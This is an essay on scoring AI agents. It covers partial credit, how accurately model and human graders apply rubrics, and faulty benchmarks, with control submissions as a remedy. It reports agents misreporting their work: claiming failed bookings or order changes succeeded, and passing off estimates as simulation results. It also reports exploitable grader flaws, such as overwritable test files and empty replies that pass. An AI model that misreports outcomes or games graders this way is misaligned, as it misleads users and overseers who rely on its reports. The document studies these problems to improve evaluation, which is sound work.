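A mean score treats every tenth of a point alike, whether an agent goes from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 0.9 to 1. But the last tenth may be much harder to earn. Geoff Masters dealt with this problem in *A Rasch Model for Partial Credit Scoring* (1982), which concerns test questions that people solve in ordered steps, with a point for each step. His partial credit model gives each step its own difficulty:

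ln(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = θ − δₖ

*P*ₖ is the probability of scoring exactly *k* points, θ is the person's ability and δₖ is the difficulty of step *k*. When ability equals the difficulty of step *k*, scores of *k* and *k* − 1 are equally likely.

Suppose the slow-database task is worth two points. The first, for putting a copy of the data in another region, has a difficulty of −1, and the second, for sending readers to that copy, has a difficulty of 2. An agent with an ability of 0.5 is *e*^1.5, or about 4.5, times as likely to score 1 as 0, and also about 4.5 times as likely to score 1 as 2. It therefore has about a 69% chance of scoring 1 and about a 15% chance each of scoring 0 or 2.

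Each point adds the same amount to the agent's score, but going from half marks to full marks takes far more improvement than going from nothing to half marks. An agent with an ability of −1 is equally likely to score 0 or 1 points, but it needs an ability of 2 to be equally likely to score 1 or 2.

If the model fits and all agents attempt the same tasks, total points rank the agents correctly. The gaps between their totals need correcting, however, because an agent that rises from 70% to 80% may have improved more than one that rises from 30% to 40%.

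Estimating the difficulties requires results from many agents, and the model assumes that one underlying ability explains all the results. That assumption is doubtful for a benchmark that covers both music and manufacturing. Checklist items also often have no fixed order, so an evaluator would have to group them into steps or treat each one as a separate question.

A step's difficulty doesn't determine how much the step is worth, even if the evaluator can estimate difficulty perfectly. Making a file run may be the easiest step in a task, yet submission X is of little use if its file doesn't run. Evaluators still have to choose weights and gates based on what the user needs.

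### When partial credit informs and when it flatters

Partial credit is most useful when agents rarely finish the task. If every agent has a full-pass rate near zero, mean scores can still show which ones are getting closer. The results for each criterion also show developers what to fix. Qin and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to create a software package and make it available from a server. The agent got the name, version, import and function right but never built the package or started the server, so it met four of six criteria and scored 0.67. An engineer could still use the work it had done.

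The same kind of score can overstate the value of work that nobody can build on. Sun and colleagues describe a task in which Claude Opus 4.7 was asked to simulate plastic flowing into a mold. It got the set-up mostly right and scored 0.476, but some of the numbers it reported were estimates, not simulation results. An engineer who didn't know which numbers were estimates would have to run the simulation again and replace the whole results file, so the agent had saved much less than half of the work.

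Guessing can also earn partial credit. In another task, the agent had to choose the better of two proposed markings on each of nine chest X-rays. A coin flip would pick the right one about half the time. Claude examined only a few of the images in detail and used rough rules for the others, but still scored 0.333 overall.

Evaluators can check whether guesses earn credit by scoring submissions that contain no real work. Qin and colleagues scored four runs in which the agent had done nothing substantial, and all four received 0. If guesses earn credit, the baseline rule can remove that credit. On a task where guessing earns 0.5 on average, a score of 0.7 becomes (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

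## How accurately human and model graders apply the standard

Human and model graders can misapply even a good rubric or reference, so the score reflects the grader's mistakes as well as the agent's.

### What a grader sees and returns

A grader normally receives the brief, the artifact and a standard, which can be a reference, a list of criteria or both. Some graders also get the record of the agent's run. Graders return a yes/no verdict, a score or a preference, usually with a short reason.

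The evidence a grader has limits which mistakes it can catch. Suppose the agent behind answer B in the slow-database task falsely reports that two replicas now serve readers worldwide. A grader that sees only this message can't tell that it's false. A grader with the configuration file can find out by checking where the address records point, and one that can send requests to the deployed set-up can test the claim without interpreting the file.

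A judge with too little information can also flag good work as faulty. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested a judge that saw only a customer-support agent's goal and final answer, and found a false-alarm rate of 33%, even with an instruction not to treat being unable to verify something as evidence of a fault. Judges of phone-operating agents have similar trouble with screenshots, according to *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026). They miss settings that didn't change visibly, and they accept screens that merely resemble the right one.

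Graders don't always do better with more material, though. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the judge decides whether an agent admits that it skipped some of the files it was supposed to review. The judge gets the agent's report and a program-generated list of the files the agent opened, but no run record. The list already shows which files the agent skipped, so the judge only has to read the report.

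### Accuracy on one criterion

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often judges get a single criterion right. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items, 1,615 on research reports and 843 on coding runs. Each item has one piece of agent work, one yes/no criterion and a human label. The coding runs are about seven times as long as the reports, and the evidence for a criterion can be anywhere in the record.

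Hired annotators and an internal group separately labeled every item in RuVerBench. They agreed on 90.4% of items, with a kappa of 0.808, and Peng and colleagues then rechecked the disagreements to settle the final labels. Graders in GDPval agreed much less often, but they had to choose the better of two whole deliverables, which is harder. RuVerBench also leaves out criteria that were ambiguous, depended on taste or bundled several conditions together, which graders using an ordinary rubric would have to apply.

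The main measure is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of met criteria judged met + share of unmet criteria judged unmet)

Peng and colleagues calculate balanced accuracy separately for four types of criterion and average the results. Plain accuracy would be misleading because the coding agents met 698 of their 843 criteria. A judge that marked every criterion as met would be right 83% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

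| Grader | Research reports | Coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal annotators | 93.6 | 86.2 |

The best model judge for each kind of work is about as accurate as the average of the two human groups (94.5 for reports and 90.5 for coding runs). On coding runs, however, the hired annotators beat every model by more than five points. The comparison somewhat favors people because their labels helped determine the correct answers, so if both groups made the same mistake, it was counted as correct. The models also date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

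Judges made two main kinds of mistake. Sometimes they accepted partial evidence. One criterion required a coding agent to read a file before editing it, and Gemini passed a run in which the agent had created a file and then edited it without reading it. At other times they applied requirements that weren't in the criteria. Claude failed a report that described GitHub's filter for code matching public sources, because the report didn't call the filter a necessary safeguard.

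The three models in the table mostly made different mistakes. On average, only 16% of their errors overlapped for reports and 21% for coding runs. None of them was consistently strict. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding runs but more lenient about reports, and Claude was the opposite.

### Batching, prompts and repeated votes

Checking each criterion in a separate call is expensive because the judge has to reread the whole run each time. Peng and colleagues tried putting several criteria into one call. For research reports, this made little difference in most cases, and no model lost more than two points with four criteria per call. For coding runs, however, Kimi K2.6 lost 31 points and GLM-5.1 lost 23 with four criteria per call, which leaves both close to guessing.

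Changing the prompt had less predictable effects. An instruction to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's coding score by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

These experiments used only a fifth of the items. If that sample had the usual mix, it contained about 29 unmet coding criteria across four types, and one changed verdict could move a score by nearly two points. Small differences between prompts could therefore be noise, but the batching losses are too large for that.

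The third experiment asked the same model several times and took the majority verdict. If each call is right with probability *p*, the majority of three is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If a judge is right about a criterion with probability *p* = 0.8, the majority of three independent votes is right with probability 0.90. But with *p* = 0.3 the majority is right with probability only 0.22, so voting makes a judge worse on criteria that it usually gets wrong. Most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes, which added up to about four points on coding runs and about one on reports. GPT-OSS-120B did 3.6 points worse with nine votes than with one. With single votes, it had been wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the criteria, and voting made those errors more frequent.

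Different models make different mistakes, so one vote from each of three models might correct more errors than three votes from one model. Peng and colleagues tested only repeated votes from the same model.

### From one verdict to a whole rubric

If a judge grades 95% of criteria correctly and its errors are independent, it has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of grading a 20-criterion rubric without a mistake. At 90% accuracy, that chance falls to 12%. The average number of mistakes per rubric is one at 95% accuracy and two at 90%.

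Whether this matters depends on how the evaluator combines the verdicts. Suppose an agent meets a share *m* of the criteria and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in both directions. The expected score is

0.95*m* + 0.05(1 − *m*) = 0.05 + 0.9*m*

An agent that meets 70% of the criteria therefore scores 68% on average. Its score on a single task is typically off by about five points, because one wrong verdict out of 20 changes the score by five points. Over 100 tasks, these errors largely cancel out, and the average is usually within one point of 68%. The remaining bias affects every agent in the same way, so it doesn't change their order. It does shrink the differences slightly, so agents 20 points apart appear 18 points apart.

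Judge errors matter far more under an all-or-nothing rule, because a perfect artifact passes only if the judge makes no mistake. An agent that did every task perfectly would have a full-pass rate of 36%.

Judges' errors, like agents' errors, often come in clusters. A judge that misunderstands one brief may get most of that rubric wrong, then grade the next 19 tasks without a mistake. If a judge is right on 95% of verdicts, and all 20 verdicts on a rubric are right or wrong together, then 95% of rubrics contain no mistake and the other 5% are entirely wrong. Evaluators can find out whether errors cluster by comparing human and model verdicts on complete rubrics rather than on criteria picked from many different tasks.

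### One overall mark or many small verdicts

Evaluators could avoid adding up so many verdicts by asking the judge for one overall mark. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, compared five methods:

- Single rubric: the judge gets the experts' rubric and returns one score.
- Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
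- List of items: the judge checks each required item in a separate call, and a program adds up the results.
- Criteria decomposition: a model splits the rubric into weighted subcriteria for the judge.
- Prompt optimization: a program called DSPy searches for instructions that work well on artificial examples.

They tested the methods on school essays, biology answers, chatbots' replies to harmful requests, and agents' attempts to order DNA through a supplier's software. Experts or trained graders had already scored all of this work. The table shows how far GPT-4.1's scores were from theirs on average, as a fraction of the scale. Lower is better, and a dash marks an unreported combination.

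| Method | Essays | Biology answers | Harmful requests | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.120 | 0.098 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.436 | 0.133 |
| List of items | – | 0.144 | – | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | – | 0.235 | – |
| Prompt optimization | 0.202 | 0.122 | 0.469 | 0.188 |

The single rubric was best or nearly best everywhere, though the weaker models sometimes did better with a list. On the biology answers, for example, a list cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155. Small pilots with three nonexpert graders each suggest that GPT-4.1 with a single rubric was slightly more accurate than the graders on essays and about as accurate on biology. Dev and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much as the human graders.

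This seems to conflict with the usual advice to split rubrics into separate checks, and with RuVerBench, where judges of coding runs did best with one criterion at a time. The origin of the criteria probably explains part of the difference. The people who scored the essays and the harmful replies gave overall verdicts. A model then divided the rubric into parts they had never scored, and any part with the wrong weight adds error. Whether a reply helps someone do harm isn't naturally the sum of nine smaller questions. The criteria in RuVerBench, by contrast, were separate requirements from the start.

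That doesn't explain the DNA orders, where checking items separately also did worse. But this was the only agent benchmark of the four, with 70 runs, and all the judges were older models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The results are a good reason to try a single rubric first, but not to assume it will do better on long agent runs with current models.

### Does seeing the reference make a judge rigid?

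A judge that sees the experts' solution might mark down submissions that look different from it. *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on software repairs. Its judge is an agent that reads the submitted code, runs tests and can write new ones. The judge graded the same submissions with and without the official solution. The error rates below count any disagreement with the benchmark's original test scripts as the judge's error.

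| Task | Error | With the reference | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the code | False acceptance | 8.7% | 14.3% |
| Fixing the code | False rejection | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Writing tests | False acceptance | 35.2% | 34.9% |
| Writing tests | False rejection | 0.2% | 0.2% |

With the reference, the judge accepted fewer faulty fixes and rejected almost no additional good ones. The reference brought no such benefit when the judge graded tests that agents had written. It mainly affected the marks the judge based on reading the code, and barely changed those based on running it.

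A reference solution can help a judge without becoming a template that the agent's work must match. In one case, an agent had to make a discussion forum delete users' old profile pictures. The official solution deleted every picture a user had ever uploaded, while the agent's code deleted only the current one. By comparing the two, the judge found a requirement it might otherwise have missed. It then wrote its own test and confirmed that the agent's code left old files behind after a user deleted their account.

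The 0.3% false-rejection rate covers only work that the test scripts passed, so it doesn't show how the judge treats more unusual solutions. Guan and colleagues criticize the scripts for rejecting valid alternatives, yet they treat the scripts' results as correct in this comparison. If the judge correctly passes a fix that a script wrongly fails, it is counted as a false acceptance. In a separate check, people sided with the judge in 98.6% of 371 disagreements with the scripts, but they had first read the judge's reasoning and the official solution, which may have swayed them.

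The judge may also have been too rigid on longer tasks. When agents had to set up the software, fix it and write tests in one session, their code scored 18.4 points higher if the judge had no reference. Guan and colleagues conclude that the judge is too generous without one, but the rubric for these tasks describes top-quality code as "highly aligned with gold direction", where "gold" means the official solution. The rubric for code fixes alone has no such wording, and the gap there was only 4.4 points. Agents may therefore have lost some of the 18.4 points for solving the problem differently.

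The judge in the *Agent Planning Benchmark* grades a plan by how well it meets the task's requirements, not by how closely it matches the reference. Under an explicit rule, departing from the reference path is not in itself a logic error if the plan is feasible and respects the constraints. In a related test, Gemini 3 Pro criticized agents' plans using the benchmark's grades and error categories, and the agents then revised them. When the agents carried out both versions, the revised plans did better on average for all three models tested. The criticism was therefore useful, but the test doesn't measure how often the judge accepts a valid plan that differs from the reference.

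### When the judge treats extra details as inventions

*NEIGHBOR* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports a model judge that behaved very differently. NEIGHBOR is an agent that answers residents' questions about matters such as repairs and service charges, using local documents and the residents' own records. One expert and the model judge each scored 350 answers from seven systems, which all answered the same 50 questions. Both graders received the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, and used the same six dimensions and weights.

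The expert could accept reasonable details that weren't in the reference, as long as they didn't contradict it. But the judge had to count any specific contact, address, clause or amount as fabricated unless it was in the reference or implied by the question.

In one case, the reference answer said that a separate policy sets the fee rates. Three versions of NEIGHBOR looked up the rates and stated them. The expert gave each answer 8 out of 10 for avoiding made-up facts, while the judge gave 2 or 3.

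The judge's ranking of the seven systems was close to the expert's, with a correlation of 0.93, but they gave the top score to different systems. The expert scored the full version, which searches both documents and records, at 7.74 and a version that searches only documents at 7.16. The judge scored the full version at 5.80 and the documents-only version at 6.04, so a developer who relied on the judge would have picked the system the expert rated lower.

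Yang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the rule about extra details. That rule probably explains much of it, but the judge also gave answers that used tools lower marks for empathy, compliance and conciseness. The judge's scores for these answers averaged 1.28 points below the expert's. The dimension for made-up facts accounts for less than half of that, 0.57 points (a gap of 2.29 multiplied by its weight of 0.25). The expert also saw all seven answers to a question together, which may have affected the marks. Having the same judge grade the answers under each rule in turn would isolate the effect of the rules.

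We also can't be sure the expert was right about every extra detail, because neither grader received the documents the agent had found. A plausible but invented detail would pass under the expert's rule, and agreement on a fee among three versions of the same model isn't independent confirmation.

### The instruction that reconciles these results

All three judges had a reference, but they had different instructions for handling work that departed from it:

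| Source | How the judge should treat a departure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | Extract the requirements from the issue and the reference, then check whether the code meets them | Fewer false acceptances of code fixes, with almost no increase in false rejections |
| *Agent Planning Benchmark* | Accept a different path if it is feasible and respects the constraints | Criticism in these terms helped agents improve their plans |
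| Yang and colleagues | Count specific details missing from the reference as fabricated | Much lower marks than the expert's for answers that used tools |

The instruction is the most plausible explanation for the different results, although the tasks and models also differed. A reference shows a judge one way to succeed. If the instructions rule out anything not in the reference, even a very capable judge will reject valid alternatives.

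In the slow-database task, a judge using the third kind of rule would fail answer A because the reference contains no multi-region cluster. A judge using the first kind would identify that the weighted records serve to send readers to a copy, and would pass answer A because the cluster does the same. It would also have a reason to fail answer B, whose records send readers back to the main database.

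Factual details need a slightly different rule. The judge can mark a detail wrong if it contradicts a correct reference. If the reference doesn't mention the detail, the judge needs another source, and Yang and colleagues suggest providing the passages that the agent retrieved. When no source is available, the fairest verdict is "unverified", which evaluators can count separately from correct and fabricated details.

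### Crediting a fluent account of a failed task

Agents often report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this "false success" and measures it on AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps. Among agents that explicitly signal when they have finished, false success accounted for 75.8% of failures. Some agents had looked at the data but changed nothing. Judges tended to believe them because the judges took a long, complicated series of actions as a sign that the task was done.

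*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that tried to book a flight. The booking tool returned an error because the payment didn't add up, but the agent told the customer the booking had succeeded. A judge with a general-purpose rubric passed the run, even though the record it read included the error.

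Quinn and colleagues tried to fix this by giving a model the runs that the judge had misgraded and their true outcomes, and having it rewrite the rubric. The new rubric included instructions to look for specific evidence, such as tool calls without errors and a confirmed result. On 52 failed customer-service runs, the judge wrongly passed nine with the old rubric and six with the new one, a reduction of a third, although they describe it as roughly half.

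The improvement is a difference of three runs, and the judge was a small model with seven billion parameters. It recognized only two of the ten successful runs, whichever rubric it used, so it is too unreliable to grade agents. Learning a rubric from known failures may still be useful, but it needs to be tested with a stronger judge.

An agent's confident report can mislead human graders as well as model judges. In a shopping task described in *GAUGE* (2026), a customer wanted to change all pending T-shirt orders to a purple, V-necked version. The agent missed one pending order, so the task failed, but it said that it had made both changes, and the customer ended the conversation satisfied. A model judge gave the interaction 7 out of 7, and a human panel gave it 5.5.

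Errors like these don't cancel out over many tasks. Suppose two agents each complete 50 out of 100 tasks. The judge wrongly passes five failures from the agent that describes its failures plainly, and 20 from the agent that describes them as successes. If the judge also passes every real success, the agents score 55% and 70% despite being equally capable. Adding more tasks would only make the false difference look more certain.

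Evaluators can reduce this problem by telling judges to ignore the agent's own claims, as Qin and colleagues did for their checklists. Checking the result directly, where possible, is safer still. In the T-shirt task, a program could check whether each pending order had changed.

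## When valid work is rejected and faulty work accepted

A grader can apply a scoring rule perfectly and still give the wrong verdict if the rule is wrong. Programs do most of the grading on the benchmarks below, so few of the grading errors come from misreading a rubric.

### A checklist applied to ten benchmarks

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) present a checklist for finding faults in agent benchmarks. They based it on a survey of 17 popular benchmarks, faults that other researchers had documented, and their own experience building benchmarks. One part covers outcome validity, which means work passes if and only if it completes the task. Another covers task validity, which means an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The last part covers how the benchmark's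 creators report results.

They applied the checklist to ten open-source benchmarks, then ran experiments to measure the effect of the faults they found. Seven benchmarks had flawed outcome checks, seven had flawed tasks or set-ups, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting. These are the main new faults:

| Benchmark | What agents do | Fault | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Serve airline and shop customers | Doing nothing passes the tasks that are meant to be impossible | 38% of airline tasks, 6% of shop tasks |
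| SWE-Lancer | Build software features | Agents can overwrite the test files | A score of 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Write code for graphics processors | Tests vary the input numbers but not their arrangement in memory | Correctness overstated by 31 points |
| WebArena | Use websites | The checks ignore irrelevant extra text, and a model judge accepts empty replies on some tasks | Scores overstated by 1.4–5.2% |
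| OSWorld | Operate a computer | Websites have changed, so the checks look for page elements that no longer exist | 13 of 46 browser tasks broken |

Some τ-bench tasks are impossible, such as a customer's request to change a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the benchmark counts the task as a success if the booking database is unchanged. An agent that returns empty replies therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passes 35%. Another 2% of the airline tasks are graded only on whether the reply contains certain text from the database, so an agent could pass them by printing the whole database.

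Some of these figures measure only how much an agent could gain from a fault. For example, a capable agent that checks the ticket rules and refuses the impossible tasks has earned its marks on them. The KernelBench figure is better evidence of an actual error, because Zhu and colleagues got it by re-examining code that an agent had written.

OSWorld is the only benchmark in the table where the fault causes valid work to be rejected. Zhu and colleagues report that the fault lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points. Thirteen of the 46 browser tasks, or 28%, are broken, so the agent would have to pass all 13 after repair for the loss to be that large.

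False acceptances may dominate the table partly because they are easier to demonstrate. Anyone can submit an empty reply and see whether it passes. To show that a benchmark rejects valid work, somebody has to examine failed submissions and recognize the valid ones.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

OpenAI did this kind of review for SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs mentioned earlier. It had already created the benchmark by cleaning up an older one in 2024, when three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems and OpenAI kept 500. The best score later rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The researchers wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault.

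They picked the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault that an engineer reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, which is 82 of the 138:

- In 49 problems (35.5%), the tests were too narrow, because they required details of one particular implementation.
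- In 26 problems (18.8%), the tests were too wide, because they checked for functions that the brief didn't mention.
- The other 7 (5.1%) had miscellaneous faults.

One of the narrow tests belongs to a problem about drawing diagrams from Python code. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name. The brief doesn't mention this function, so a working fix that uses another name fails before any test runs. One of the wide tests comes from a code change that fixed three separate bugs in a mathematics function. The tests check all three, but the brief describes only one.

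OpenAI's audit gives the figure missing from the criticism by Gorinova and colleagues, but the 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model kept failing, where faults are most likely. The 82 faulty problems it found make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The true share may be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems. o3 consistently passed the tests for those problems, so the tests accept at least one solution, but they could still reject other valid fixes or accept faulty ones.

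If the 82 faulty problems were impossible, no agent could score above 83.6%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that isn't in the brief. The model's reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the brief for some problems. The narrow tests therefore give an advantage to models trained on the project's later code.

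The tests in SWE-bench Verified also accept some incorrect fixes. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that incorrect fixes could pass the tests for 5.2% of the problems, and they report that this made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

### Does a shared reference rank agents fairly?

Evaluators often defend a strict reference by arguing that all agents face the same one, so the best agent will still come first even though every score may be too low. Yang and colleagues defended exact matching in AMBIG-IAC this way.

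Suppose agents P and Q each give a correct answer on 80% of tasks. P follows the reference's conventions, such as its names, units and layout, in 90% of its correct answers, while Q follows them in 50%. Exact matching accepts only the correct answers that follow the conventions:

- P scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.
- Q scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

P and Q are equally capable, but P scores 32 points higher. A weaker agent that is right on 50% of tasks but follows the conventions as often as P would score 45% and also beat Q. Even if Q solved every task, it would score only 50%, and P could beat that by being right on 56% of tasks.

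An agent's expected score under any pass/fail rule is

score = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*f*

where *c* is the share of tasks the agent gets right, *a* is the share of its correct answers that the scorer accepts, and *f* is the share of its wrong answers that the scorer accepts. If *a* and *f* are the same for every agent, and *a* is larger than *f*, then a higher *c* always gives a higher score. The ranking survives even if the scorer rejects half of all valid work. If *a* or *f* differs between agents, the ranking survives only where the real difference in *c* is large enough to outweigh it. For Q to outrank P in the example, Q would have to be right 1.8 times as often.

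An evaluator can test this condition by having experts review a sample of each agent's rejected outputs. On 100 tasks, the scorer rejects 28 of P's outputs, 8 of them valid (29%), and 60 of Q's, 40 of them valid (67%). Reviewing about 30 rejected outputs from each agent would probably be enough to show a difference this large. If the scorer accepts no faulty work, adding the valid rejected outputs to the accepted ones gives both agents their true success rate of 80%.

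*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) examined SWE-Milestone, a benchmark in which some coding tasks build on earlier ones. Of its 98 graded milestones, 25 had at least one test that depended on a name or file path that the brief didn't state and an agent couldn't infer. Units of code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar units without one. Even so, removing the affected tests left the leaderboard's ranking mostly unchanged.

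However, the scores within individual software projects changed, and the affected tests favored agents that reproduced the original names. The overall ranking is therefore less reliable for a company choosing an agent for one kind of project than for a reader who wants a rough order of all the agents.

Ding also checked four other benchmarks. Hidden requirements affected a third or more of the tasks when the briefs came from release notes or a language model's summaries, but almost none when the creators had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests.

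*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) reports a case in which two agents faced the same grading rule, but the software applied it consistently to only one of them. On a public leaderboard, a general-purpose agent trailed an agent built for airline customer service by 13 points on tasks that involve the airline's database. The general-purpose agent often ended its conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grader, so only about half of its runs were graded, and the leaderboard stored the rest as failures. When Liu graded the ungraded runs under the benchmark's own rule, the gap closed.

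Small score gaps are an unreliable basis for ranking agents, even when no agent has a clear advantage. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that the scores of neighboring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the size of the errors in its tests. Correcting those errors reordered neighbors no more than deleting a random sixth of each agent's passes did, so the order of close competitors was already unreliable before the correction.

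A shared reference is most trustworthy for comparing agents that work in similar ways. Two agents that use the same model and output format, and differ only in how they choose questions, will probably follow the reference's conventions about equally often. Agents from different companies may have been trained on different code, so comparing them requires the check on rejected work.

### When an agent is better than the reference

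References contain mistakes, and an agent that avoids them loses marks, as happened on TB-MathModel's dragon-dance problem.

Suppose a test has yes/no questions and the expert who wrote the answer key is right on 90% of them. A perfect agent scores 90%. A second expert who is also right 90% of the time, but makes independent mistakes, agrees with the key when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

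An agent that repeats all the first expert's mistakes scores 100%.

If an agent's mistakes are independent of the key's, the agent scores 0.1 + 0.8*c*, where *c* is again the share it gets right. A score of 86% would then mean that it is right 95% of the time, more often than either expert. But a less accurate agent could also reach 86% by sharing some of the first expert's mistakes, so an agent that beats the second expert's 82% isn't necessarily more accurate than that expert.

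When a task has several good answers, experts can score below 100% without making any mistakes. It therefore helps to have independent experts do the tasks and to grade their work the same way as the agents' work. Their average score is a rough ceiling for competent work under that grading rule.

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report such a figure in *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction*. Their benchmark has 1,200 questions about videos of physical activities, many filmed in kitchens and factories. Half are multiple-choice questions about what an action requires or causes. The other half ask for written answers, for instance on how to recover when a step goes wrong, and a model judge grades these against a rubric.

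Experts' answers scored 86.97. The best model, a small one that Lu and colleagues trained for this kind of question, scored 45.28, and GPT-6 Astra scored 43.04. Models that answered without seeing the video scored between 18 and 23. The useful part of the scale runs from about 20 to 87, so GPT-6 Astra is roughly a third of the way from guessing to expert level.

The overall expert score doesn't show why the experts lost 13 points. They may have made mistakes, the rubric may have rejected good answers, or some questions may have been ambiguous. If most of the points were lost because the rubric rejected good answers, a model could do better work than the experts and still score below 87.

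The ceiling also depends on the judge. Lu and colleagues compared the judge's scores with three experts' scores on 900 model answers. The judge gave 3.04 points more on average, and its scores typically differed from the experts' average by 5.58 points. When three model judges scored the same answers, some models' scores varied by almost 8 points, although the same model always came first. Comparing experts with agents is therefore of little use unless the same judge scores both.

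GPT-5.6 Sol annotated the videos, generated the questions and answers, and judged the written responses. Two experts checked every candidate question that reached the final stage of selection, but any bias in the model could still affect both the answer key and the grading. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this risk of correlated biases. The experts currently outscore the best model by 42 points, so there is little doubt that they are ahead, but these uncertainties will matter much more once models score in the 80s.

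A pass mark set at human level also obscures differences between strong agents. Dong and colleagues rescored published runs from ALE-Bench, in which agents earn contest scores. When they counted a run as a pass if it beat the median human, the top ten agents tied, although their contest scores differed. Nearly half of the runs beat that human, and a pass/fail result doesn't show by how much. A higher pass mark would only postpone the problem, so Dong and colleagues recommend a graded score.

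*OWE-Bench* (2026) has no pass mark for its engineering tasks and scores properties such as speed, cost and geometric error on a continuous scale. Each task has a floor score for invalid submissions and a baseline score for the solution the agent starts with. Continuous scoring works well when more speed or less error is always better. A legal memo or a cloud design has no such measurement, so experts have to compare submissions with the reference side by side to recognize better-than-expert work.

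### Submissions with a known score

Evaluators can find many of these faults before they test any agent, by grading submissions whose correct score they already know. Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, recommends such control submissions as part of quality assurance, together with fairness rules for rubrics and pilot tests that validate the judges. These are the four most useful controls:

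| Control submission | Correct result | Example of a fault it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| The reference | Full marks | OSWorld's checks for page elements that no longer exist |
| An empty submission | Zero | τ-bench's credit for doing nothing |
| A known valid alternative | Pass | The test that imports `get_annotation` |
| A near copy with one fatal fault | Fail | KernelBench's failure to vary the arrangement of data |

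AMBIG-IAC's structural score would fail on the last two rows for the slow-database task, because it ranks the near copy above the design that works.

The reference is the easiest control to run, but evaluators who rely on outside websites or services need to rerun it regularly. OSWorld's checks, for example, worked at release, and the websites they relied on changed later.

An empty submission should get no partial credit either. If a task is meant to be impossible, the brief could ask the agent to explain why, and the grader could check that the agent gave the right reason, so that an empty reply would fail.

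Valid alternatives take more work to find. A second expert can produce one by doing the task without seeing the reference. An easier method is to change something in the reference that shouldn't matter, such as the name of a new function, and check that the changed version still passes. Ding tried something similar by withholding one hidden name from the reference at a time. In 126 of 128 cases, the tests for that unit of code no longer compiled.

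An evaluator can easily produce a near copy by breaking one important thing in the reference. It is harder to choose faults that real agents might make. Zhu and colleagues found a good example in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and uses the delay to work out what the database contains. The benchmark checked whether the pause command appeared in the database's log, but a command can be logged without being carried out, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query. This flaw in the check had inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

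A few near copies can't establish that false acceptances are rare. If the scorer rejects all 20 randomly chosen faulty submissions, its true false acceptance rate could still be as high as 14%. The controls also miss faults that nobody thought to try, so it makes sense to add a submission that attacks the scorer. SWE-Lancer would have failed this check because agents could replace the tests in its password-protected archive without the password.

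*MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses controls like these on a benchmark for teams of agents. Its 48 tasks concern business operations and software, with interdependent parts. The graders check the final result and don't require a particular sequence of actions. Chen and colleagues checked that no task counted as complete in its starting state and calibrated the graders with valid, alternative and invalid results.

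Without these controls, a reader could reasonably suspect that the benchmark's scores were low because most of the tasks were broken. No system fully solved more than three of the 48 tasks (6.25%), and the best average for partial progress was 24%. Even with the controls, a grader may reject a good solution that nobody tried, so evaluators should still read the failed submissions.

Patterns in agents' results can help evaluators find faulty tasks. Zhu and colleagues recommend investigating when agents consistently fail easy tasks, which may be impossible, or succeed only on difficult ones, which may have a shortcut. In CVE-Bench, agents consistently passed tasks involving one kind of attack because they could directly access a server that they were supposed to reach only through the website under attack. Closing the shortcut lowered success rates by 10%.

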